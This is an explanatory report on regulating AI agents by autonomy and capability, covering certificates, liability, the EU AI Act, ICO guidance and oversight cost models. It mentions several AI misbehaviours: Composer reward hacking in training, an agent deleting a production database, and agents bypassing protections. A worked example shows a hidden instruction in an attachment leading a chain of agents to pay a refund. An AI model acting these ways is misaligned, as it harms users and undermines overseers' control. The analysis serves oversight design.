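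Osogami suggests that the agent could track its own actions, with the limit built into its objective so that it either finishes in time or shuts down. A counter in the harness seems safer, because a model trained to respect a limit might find a way around it, just as Composer found ways to collect rewards that Cursor had not intended. Osogami accepts that malicious users will exploit technical loopholes and would rely on legal penalties to deter them.

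### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose certifying how an agent behaves instead of counting its actions. An autonomy certificate would state the highest of their five autonomy levels at which an agent may operate. The issuer could be a government body such as AISI, a company, or a nonprofit such as METR, which evaluates what AI agents can do. Feng and colleagues compare the certificate to the security certificates that firms such as Cloudflare provide for websites.

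A developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. This is modeled on the safety case, in which a company presents evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. The issuer would run its own private tests and compare the results with the developer's argument. If the results supported the argument, the issuer would grant the certificate, which other developers and agents could read in the agent's metadata. Otherwise the developer would have to revise the agent or the argument.

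Each certificate would apply to one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. It could lapse when any of these changed, and the developer would have to repeat the procedure, although a minor update might get a faster review. For instance, a new tool that can alter a database creates new situations in which the agent should ask for approval.

Products that change constantly would be hard to certify. If every update required a renewal, Composer's developer would need about 1,750 renewals a year at its fastest reported pace of updates. The issuer would have to treat most updates as minor, or certify mainly the harness, which may change less often.

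How well the issuer can verify an agent's level also depends on which part of the product keeps it there. If the harness blocks every command until a person approves it, the issuer can inspect the code and try to get around the block. If the model itself triggers the approval requests, the issuer can only sample its behavior, and a rare failure to request approval could take millions of runs to find.

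Feng and colleagues expect a certificate to help evaluators choose what to test, but it would not show that an agent is safe. Evaluators might focus on long-term planning for an agent at L4 or L5, and on how the agent decides when to consult the user for one at L2 or L3. Feng and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the levels. An L4 agent that can earn money after one quick approval is about as risky as an L5 agent that earns it alone. A law that imposed heavy duties at L5 and light ones at L4 would therefore encourage developers to add an approval button that users click without thinking.

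### The comparison with self-driving cars

Liability law determines who pays after something has gone wrong. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, takes its approach from British law on self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat is not criminally responsible for how the car drives while it is driving itself, and the company behind the technology is responsible instead. Under a 2018 act covering civil claims, the insurer pays the victim promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. If the car hands control back with enough warning, responsibility returns to the person.

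Interface would apply the same principle to agents, using five levels of its own based on how general the agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and which tools and environments it can reach. Users would bear most of the liability at the lowest levels, and developers would bear more of it at the highest. The brief is not entirely consistent about level 3. In its summary, responsibility starts to shift at that level, but in a later passage users are still in charge there.

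The levels would mainly help courts decide how much care to expect from each party. For level 5, Interface thinks strict liability may be appropriate, which would make a developer pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Interface would also often hold the companies that build the model and the software around it jointly responsible, so that an injured person doesn't have to find out which of them made the mistake. For Composer, this could let a victim claim against Moonshot, Cursor or both.

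The comparison with cars is weakest where users can change the level of autonomy themselves, because a driver can't turn an ordinary car into a self-driving one by changing a setting. Suppose the Composer agent on the programmer's laptop deletes customers' records. If the programmer approved the command, Interface's principle makes the programmer responsible. If automatic approval was on, the principle shifts responsibility towards the developer, even though the programmer turned it on.

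Interface recognizes this as a moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when someone else will pay. It responds that users should still take care in choosing and overseeing an agent, and that neither side should escape liability completely. This seems right, but it makes the autonomy level less decisive. A court would have to ask who turned off the approvals, whether the developer had warned about it, and who left the database password on the laptop.

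British law also requires a regulator to authorize a self-driving car before anyone can use it on the road. The person inside can rely on that approval, but users of AI agents have no equivalent. Interface asks whether level 5 agents should need authorization in some high-risk settings, but leaves the question open. When it published the brief in April 2025, self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads, so nobody knew how well the liability rules would work in practice.

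Control is also easier to define for cars than for agents, because lawyers can describe it in terms of steering, braking and accelerating. Interface asks researchers to find similar criteria for agents. For coding agents, good candidates would be the power to approve commands, to grant or withdraw credentials, and to stop the agent before a command takes effect.

### How the EU's AI Act treats agents

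The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy". Most agents therefore fall under the Act, but the duties it imposes don't increase with an agent's autonomy. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that the main problem is how badly the Act's rules fit agents, not which agents it covers.

The heaviest duties for systems apply to those classed as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls into one of eight areas, including education and the administration of justice. A program that ranks job applicants for a manager may be high-risk even if it can't do anything else, but a coding agent is not high-risk just because it has a password to a bank's live database.

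The developer normally decides which class its own system belongs to. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40%. In May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines that would make self-classification harder to abuse. A general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer would not be enough if other materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. For a general agent, this rule could matter more than any measure of autonomy.

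Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can monitor them, override their output and stop them in a safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this works for agents that act faster than people can follow. A stop button is also of little use after an irreversible action.

The company that uses the system has weaker duties. It must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend it if certain risks arise. But Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear obligation for it to implement the oversight measures the developer designed. A customer might therefore be free to switch off most of a good approval process. Agents often gain autonomy this way after release, so this may be the most serious gap for anyone who wants the law to respond to deployment. A 2026 amendment also postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems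 and 2 August 2028 for others.

Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk already have legal duties, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. The code lists loss of control among the risks these developers must always assess, and calls for testing a model with the tools it would have as part of an agent. It gives little advice on how to respond to the results, such as how to stop an agent in an emergency. If Composer 2.5 exceeds the threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP, such tests could be required because of its compute, whatever its users' approval settings.

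Gardhouse and Oueslati add in their shorter article that only these model developers have to address deliberate misuse. Companies that build agents from other firms' models have only general cybersecurity duties. The Act names attacks such as poisoned training data, but not prompt injection.

Third parties whose tools an agent uses mostly fall outside the Act's categories. Railway, which hosted the PocketOS database, developed neither the model nor the agent, but its interface allowed the database to be deleted immediately. Developers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents only if they can establish a causal link to the system, which is difficult when the model, the harness, a stray token and a hosting company all contributed.

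Gardhouse and Oueslati want technical standards to explain how human oversight should work for agents, how to manage data that an agent collects continuously, and how to measure accuracy when a task, such as allocating housing assistance, has no correct answer. Measuring accuracy is less of a problem for coding agents, since software tests can at least partly check their work. Gardhouse and Oueslati also want the Commission's AI Office to explain what model developers must do about loss of control and about harm that arises only when several agents interact.

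None of this amounts to an autonomy threshold. Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to examine an agent's tools, permissions and interfaces, and to make more use of contract, tort and financial law. They also doubt that regulators have enough staff. In late 2025 the AI Office had 125 employees for all its work, while METR had about 30 just for evaluating agents. The AI Office would need far more people if every company had to submit an action space, a limit and safety evidence for each agent, as Osogami proposes.

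### Official guidance and binding law

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), starts from existing duties. On 8 October 2026 it opened a call for evidence on agents, and its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO had also made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI about agents that reportedly bypassed protections and reached external systems. It did not announce any finding that someone had broken the law.

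The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) included 45 questions in its call for evidence on agentic AI, which covered any system based on a language model and equipped with tools, memory and "some level of autonomy", according to National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026). The ICO did not set a minimum level of autonomy. One difficulty is that a company must have a lawful reason for using personal data but may not know in advance which data its agent will collect. Another, mentioned in TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026), is that agents may update other systems without approval at each step.

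The call closed on 20 November. Malcolm (2026), writing for the ICO in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, says that guidance will follow in spring 2027. He expects companies to build in privacy protections from the start and to be able to show that they comply with the law. The ICO is also preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decision-making, which would carry more legal weight than ordinary guidance.

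These duties depend mainly on which data a coding agent can reach. The agent on the programmer's laptop can open customers' records, so data protection law applies however little compute went into the model. An agent in a container that holds only code may not handle any personal data. A permission list would help a company work out its duties under this law too.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary. It advises companies to limit an agent's autonomy and access, and to decide in advance which steps need a person's approval. NIST, the American standards agency, is working on standards for agents, but companies will have to follow them only if a law or contract requires it.

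| Rule | Status | What triggers the duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Intended use or type of product |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Binding | Capability or impact, usually presumed from compute |
| California and New York frontier laws | Binding, in New York from January 2027 | Compute, with revenue for the heavier duties |
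| UK data protection law | Binding | Use of personal data |
| EU rules on algorithmic trading | Binding | A computer sets any part of an order |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Enacted in 2024 | The car drives itself |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary | None |
| ICO guidance on agents | Due in spring 2027 | Will explain existing law |

None of the general AI laws in the table uses autonomy as its trigger, although the Commission can consider autonomy when it designates a model as having systemic risk. The laws on trading and self-driving cars do use something close to autonomy. European data protection law also has special rules for when a computer alone makes a significant decision about a person. In each case, legislators could name the task the machine takes over, such as driving or placing an order. A similar law for agents is harder to write because their task, "using a computer",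 is much broader.

### Objections and replies

Autonomy levels may be too vague for a company to work out which duties it has, whereas training compute is at least a number. Interface concedes that autonomy levels are hard to measure. Composer gets different grades on different scales, and even trained researchers who inspected the same code agreed only moderately on some attributes.

Instead of using a five-level scale, a law could ask whether an agent can change live data without a person approving the change. An inspector could usually answer this from the agent's settings and credentials. Some cases would still be difficult, such as when a user approves a hundred changes with one click. Compute thresholds also raise difficult questions, such as how to count the compute used for reinforcement learning.

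Another objection is that duties based on deployment would fall on thousands of small companies, while a compute threshold affects only a few large developers. If 10,000 firms each spent ten hours a year documenting their agents, the total would be 100,000 hours, about what 50 full-time employees work in a year. Many firms would probably copy a standard form without checking anything.

Legislators could reduce this burden by giving developers the duties they can carry out once for all their customers. For example, Cursor could ship its product with approval required for deletions outside the project folder, and every small firm using it would benefit without writing anything. Only firms that gave an agent unsupervised access to other people's data or money would need duties of their own. Interface mentions that stricter liability could also discourage smaller developers, but notes that the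 evidence is inconclusive and that liability may encourage work on safety.

Developers might also understate their agents' autonomy. A company could apply for an L2 certificate while knowing that most of its customers use automatic approval, or it could count each script as a single action. The issuer's private tests would catch some of this, but they can't show what customers do later, so a regulator might require figures from usage logs. It could also treat the highest level a product allows as its actual level unless the developer proves otherwise.

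Under Interface's proposal, the developer would want to show after an accident that the user was in control, and the user would want to show the opposite. These opposing incentives could help a court establish the facts, provided someone had kept good logs, which Interface recommends requiring.

Some people doubt that new rules are needed. In the blog post *AI agents*, Neely (2026), an Australian governance adviser, argues that existing law already covers most of the harms agents cause, and that companies should name a person who answers for each agent. After reading the ICO's announcement, he added that it remains an open question whether existing law works well enough in practice. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees important gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

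How well existing law works probably depends on the harm. A claimant usually has to identify the damage, show who was responsible, and prove that reasonable care would have prevented it. At PocketOS, the damage was obvious and could easily have been prevented in several ways, so a court could probably reach a sensible result, even if it took a long time to divide the blame. But a person whose data leaked through an agent months ago may not know about it. The AI Act doesn't give that person a right to sue, so any claim would have to rest on other laws.

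A successful claim is also worth little if the company responsible has no money. British law addresses this problem for cars by requiring insurance, and Interface suggests specialized insurance for agents. Legislators could require it without agreeing on a scale of autonomy. Insurers would have their own reasons to ask about approvals, credentials and backups before setting a price.

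## Deciding the level of oversight from capability and autonomy together

No general AI law specifies how to combine a capability rating with an autonomy level, so companies have to work this out themselves. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe one published method, from the oil company ExxonMobil, in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They grade what an agent can do separately from what it may do, and compare the agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs a manager's approval.

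### ExxonMobil's two steps

Reviewers first give the agent a capability level from C1 to C5. That level determines the highest autonomy level, from A1 to A5, at which the company may run the agent.

| Capability | What the agent can do | Ceiling | What people do at that autonomy level |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Return a result when called, such as a recognized pattern | A1 | Do the work and call the agent for single tasks |
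| C2 | Reason well enough to help with decisions | A2 | Ask for advice, then decide and act |
| C3 | Plan and use tools for a task that a person has defined | A3 | Supervise, and approve actions that lack other safeguards |
| C4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | A4 | Set the goal and limits, without approving steps |
| C5 | Run a whole operation, monitor it and adapt | A5 | Set policies |

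The reviewers then ask whether the risk at a given autonomy level is acceptable. They consider the possible impact, whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower level. An application that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to run at A1 to A3.

The ceiling deals with a case that supervision scales handle badly, in which a company leaves a weak model to work alone. Under this method, a C2 agent may only advise, even if its mistakes would do little harm.

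But the levels measure capability only as competence. A higher rating can raise the ceiling, yet the levels don't cover the danger that a capable model gets past a barrier or helps an attacker. Anyone applying the method to a strong model has to add those dangers to the risk assessment.

### A data-repair system and an oilfield adviser

ExxonMobil runs a system that finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. A supervising agent passes each request to specialized agents, which find the gap, read the logs to diagnose the cause and start a repair job. Zheng and colleagues rate the system C4 because it can turn a goal like "find and fix data gaps" into a series of steps. They run it at A3, so a person monitors the results and approves consequential actions.

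A bad repair could corrupt other systems that use the data, or introduce errors that nobody notices. Zheng and colleagues still think A3 gives the agents an acceptable amount of freedom, because staff can check the output against reliable data and reverse the repairs. However, while staff can probably rerun a repair, another system may have used the bad data by then.

The other system advises engineers, who have about 20,000 field reports a year to review. It searches databases and manuals, reads drawings and calculates equipment sizes. Zheng and colleagues rate it C3, partly because it sends each question to one specialist agent instead of planning a longer job. They run it at A2, where it recommends and people act. Nobody can fully check its conclusions against an independent source, and a company can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

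This is a company's account of its own practice. Zheng and colleagues write that the two deployments demonstrate the method's effectiveness, but they give no error rates or incident counts and leave evaluation to future work. Their account is decent evidence that reviewers can use the levels, but nobody outside the company can tell whether running the data system at A3 prevented any harm.

### Weighing harm against the cost of review

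ExxonMobil's method leaves the meaning of "acceptable" to the reviewers. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a preprint of a textbook, try to calculate it. Their formula for the expected cost per action is

$$T(a) = c_r(1-a) + ha(1+\beta a)$$

where $a$ is the share of actions that the agent takes without review, $c_r$ is the cost of reviewing one action, and $h$ is the expected harm from one unreviewed action. The factor $\beta$ describes how much worse errors get when they spread through other unreviewed actions. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest share:

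$$a^* = \frac{c_r - h}{2\beta h}$$

If the result is zero or negative, the company should review everything. If it is one or more, individual review isn't worth its cost.

Suppose a shop's agent issues refunds. Checking one takes an employee two minutes and costs $1. One refund in a hundred is wrong and loses the shop $40, so $h$ is $0.40. With $\beta = 1.5$, the value in the book's example, $a^*$ is $0.60/1.20 = 0.5$.

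| Share without review | Review cost | Expected harm | Total per refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | $0 | $1.00 |
| Half | $0.50 | $0.35 | $0.85 |
| All | $0 | $1.00 | $1.00 |

The result is very sensitive to $h$. The shop should review nothing if $h$ is $0.20, and about 92% of refunds if it is $0.80. Darapaneni and colleagues admit that nobody has estimated the parameters. The same sensitivity affects one of their own examples, where they give an optimum of 0.78 for an agent whose harm is "a third of review cost". The formula gives 0.67 for exactly a third and 0.78 for 0.3.

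They would therefore solve the problem separately for each type of action. Some actions need a person regardless of cost, including decisions with legal effects on someone under European data protection law. The number of available reviewers is another limit.

The formula also assumes that review prevents all harm. If a reviewer catches only a share $q$ of the errors, checking an action saves about $qh$, ignoring any spread, and is worth it only if $qh > c_r$. For the inattentive user in the earlier example, who caught 18% of dangerous commands, a $1 review would be worth it only if the expected harm were above $5.56.

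In *READY or Not* (2026), an analysis of agents in companies, lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points, to 76%. More reviews can also make each one worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire and concludes that sending them more actions can make an agent less safe. The paper did not test this on people, but it is plausible given how tiring it is to click through hundreds of requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends capping each reviewer's workload and planting errors to measure how many they catch.

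### Four agents

In the four cases below, the capability and autonomy levels are judgments based on Zheng and colleagues' definitions. The workloads are invented.

| Agent | Capability | Autonomy now | Speed and scale | Autonomy it should have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent on laptops with production credentials | C4 | A4 | Several actions a minute; 6,600 a day | A3 |
| The same model in disposable containers | C4 | A4 | The same | A4 in the container, A3 for finished code |
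| Small refund agent | C3 | A4 | Seconds per refund; 10,000 requests a day | A3, with automatic limits |
| Frontier model that only advises | C2 as built, C4 with tools | A2 | Answers in seconds, but people carry them out; hundreds of users | A2 |

Oversight needs both the developer and the deployer, the company that puts the agent to use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes developers responsible for building approval screens and ways for an agent to pause and ask, and deployers responsible for choosing which kinds of oversight to use based on each action's risk, reversibility and complexity.

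### A coding agent with production credentials

Suppose ten programmers run Composer 2.5 on their laptops with automatic approval turned on and give it passwords for live systems. If each assigns it 20 tasks a day and each task takes 33 actions, it takes 6,600 actions a day in total. Zheng and colleagues list advanced coding agents as an example of C4, so A4 is within the ceiling. The risk is still unacceptable, because the agent can permanently delete customers' records faster than anyone could intervene.

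A3 requires approval for only some actions. The agent can keep editing code freely because Zheng and colleagues count a change saved in version control as reversible. Reviewing all 6,600 actions for ten seconds each would take the team over 18 hours a day. If 2% of actions affect live systems, reviewing those 132 for two minutes each would take 4.4 hours, or about 26 minutes per programmer.

The formula supports this division. If one live change in 100,000 causes a $1 million loss, the expected harm is $10 per change, which is several times the cost of two minutes of a programmer's time.

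*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a harness that blocks actions on a forbidden list, approves those on a safe list, and sends the rest to a person. Here the company might forbid deleting backups and allow edits to the project. These rules can miss a deletion hidden in a long script, so the company should also make the database password read-only wherever it can.

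The developer should require approval for deletions by default, restrict what the terminal can reach, provide logs and test the product against prompt injection. The deployer has to remove unnecessary credentials, stop programmers from switching off approvals and keep backups where the agent can't delete them. If the passwords opened only a test database with invented customers, A4 would be reasonable. If the agent could also pay suppliers, the company would need approval for payments.

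### The same model in a disposable container

When the same team moves the agents into containers with no network access or production credentials, their capability rating and speed stay the same. Mistakes can now destroy only a copy of the code, so nobody needs to approve commands. The finished change stays at A3, because a person has to accept it before it reaches customers.

That review can become the bottleneck. If each of the team's 200 daily tasks changed 181 lines, the median on Cursor's benchmark, each programmer would have to read about 3,600 lines a day. The team would need to run fewer tasks, or check minor changes with automated tests and read the risky ones closely.

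*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement on the author's website, where the agent submits every change for review and can't write to the production database. The author points out that skimming changes is rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. Researchers have rarely tested whether findings about how people review an AI's suggestions apply to its autonomous actions.

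The developer's main duties are to document what the harness sends out of the container and to disclose problems like the reward hacking found in training. The deployer sets up the container, tests whether the agent can get out, and reviews the code. A production password copied into the container, or a setting that merges code automatically, would bring back much of the laptop's risk.

### A small refund agent with many users

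The refund agent runs on a small open-weight model and handles 10,000 requests a day. It reads a complaint, looks up the order and pays the refund. Suppose tests show that it does this reliably enough for C3. The shop runs it above its ceiling, at A4, without supervision or spending limits.

Based on the earlier numbers, the shop should review half the refunds. That would take 167 hours a day, or about 21 full-time employees, and the total cost of review and errors would be $8,500.

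An automatic stop might work better. Suppose the harness halts payments when the hourly total is abnormal, and this lowers $\beta$ from 1.5 to 0.5. The formula then gives $a^* = 0.60/0.40 = 1.5$, so the shop shouldn't review refunds individually. The expected cost falls to $6,000 a day, plus the cost of running the stop. A3 allows this because Zheng and colleagues accept other safeguards in place of approval. The shop could also cap refunds and hold each one for a day so that staff can cancel it.

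So far, $h$ includes only the shop's losses. If the agent also wrongly refuses refunds, costing customers another $0.40 per request, $h$ doubles to $0.80 and the shop should review three quarters of the decisions even with the stop. A shop that ignored its customers' losses would review none. Letting refused customers appeal to a person would probably be cheaper, and it would correct many of these errors without a review of every case. A regulator has good reason to require appeals, since the shop doesn't bear the cost of a wrong refusal.

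If a software company supplies the agent, it should build the limits, test them with hostile messages and record every decision. The shop chooses the amounts, watches the totals and handles appeals. A shop that builds the agent itself from a downloaded model has both sets of duties. If there are only 50 requests a day, an employee could review them all in 100 minutes. If the agent could change the bank account that receives a refund, the shop should require approval for that action, however few requests there are.

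### A frontier model that only advises

A manufacturer lets several hundred engineers question a frontier model that can search manuals but can't change anything. As built, the system is C2 and runs at A2. Its speed matters little because nothing happens until an engineer acts.

The manufacturer needs to check important advice, but it doesn't need an approval screen. Engineers should use a separate calculation to confirm recommendations about equipment that is hard to replace, while reading the draft is enough for help with wording an email.

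The developer's duties are much heavier, because other people can use the same model for other purposes. An attacker can follow the model's instructions by hand or connect it to tools. The developer therefore has to test for dangerous abilities, watch for misuse and protect the model against theft, even if this manufacturer's use is harmless.

The manufacturer has to repeat the grading at C3 or C4 if it lets the model send orders to a machine. The result should also change if engineers start pasting the model's commands into a terminal without reading them, since nobody is then treating the commands as advice to be reviewed.

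### What each measure gets wrong by itself

| Measure used alone | Coding agent on laptops | Same model in containers | Refund agent | Frontier adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Same result as in containers | Same result as on laptops | Too light | Too strict for the manufacturer |
| Current autonomy | Strict, correctly | Too strict | Strict, correctly | Too light for the developer |
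| Worst single action | Strict, correctly | Light, correctly | Too light | Too light for the developer |

A rule based on training compute alone would exempt the refund agent from the heaviest duties, even though it makes thousands of payments a day. A rule based on autonomy alone would require the same supervision for the containers as for live systems, and would not account for the help an advisory model can give an attacker. A permission list that leaves out volume would make the refund agent look trivial, because its worst single refund may be only $100.

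Scale can also mislead by itself. The agents in containers take 6,600 actions a day, but most of their errors disappear with the container.

### Grading the parts instead of the whole

Each specialized agent in ExxonMobil's data system is C3, but the system as a whole is C4. Zheng and colleagues therefore grade the whole system, since grading only the agents would miss that together they can diagnose a fault and act on the diagnosis.

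Darapaneni and colleagues give an example from an Indian revenue department. One agent summarizes a citizen's complaint, another drafts a response, and a third can pay a refund of up to 5,000 rupees. An attachment contains a hidden instruction to pay a refund. The summary includes the instruction, the drafting agent treats it as part of the file, and the paying agent receives what looks like an internal request. The summarizing agent can't pay anyone, so it would probably get a low risk grade, although the attack enters through it.

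Longer chains of agents are also more likely to lose the user's intent. If, for illustration, each agent has a 97% chance of preserving it, the chance of losing it is about 14% with five agents and 26% with ten. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents responsible for consistent oversight across the chain. For a team of agents in Grok Build, that seems to include SpaceX, even when the models come from other companies.

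### Keeping an old grade after an update

A grade applies to one version of the model, harness and permissions. The current edition of Singapore's voluntary framework, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), recommends procedures for managing changes because small changes can have outsized effects in complex systems.

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains when a company can regrade an agent from its existing logs. If the company wants to stop the agent at a lower risk score, it can replay old sessions to find where the new rule would have stopped them. This works only if nothing else has changed, including the model behind a fixed name. Composer 2.5 could keep its name through many updates, so last month's logs may come from a different model.

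Logs are also insufficient when the agent can continue after a refusal, because they don't show what it would have tried next. Zhao and colleagues tested two rules that allow this on coding agents in a sandbox, and could not tell from a log of 7,200 sessions whether either rule was safe enough. They then restarted the blocked sessions from saved states and reached the same decisions as live tests with about half the agent calls.

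This suggests that when updates are frequent, the developer should announce changes to the model and harness and rerun a fixed set of tests for destructive commands and prompt injection. The deployer should save the states and logs needed for its own tests, and regrade the agent when adding a tool, a credential or a large group of users.

### Treating an untested model as a weak one

A start-up may train an open-weight model further and never test the result for dangerous abilities. It would be a mistake to exempt that model from oversight because nobody has shown it to be dangerous. The base model's scores aren't enough to judge it by either, because further training can add a lot of ability, as it did with Composer 2.

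When evidence about a model is missing, reviewers should assume that it is unreliable and set a low ceiling on its autonomy. They should also design the barriers on the assumption that the model may be good at getting past them.

The company can then start with a container or read-only access and should slowly give the agent more freedom as evidence accumulates. Even if the ten programmers' agents went a month without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as one every ten days, by the rule for estimating rare error rates. The company might reasonably stop reviewing reversible edits after that month, but it should keep requiring approval for deleting live data.
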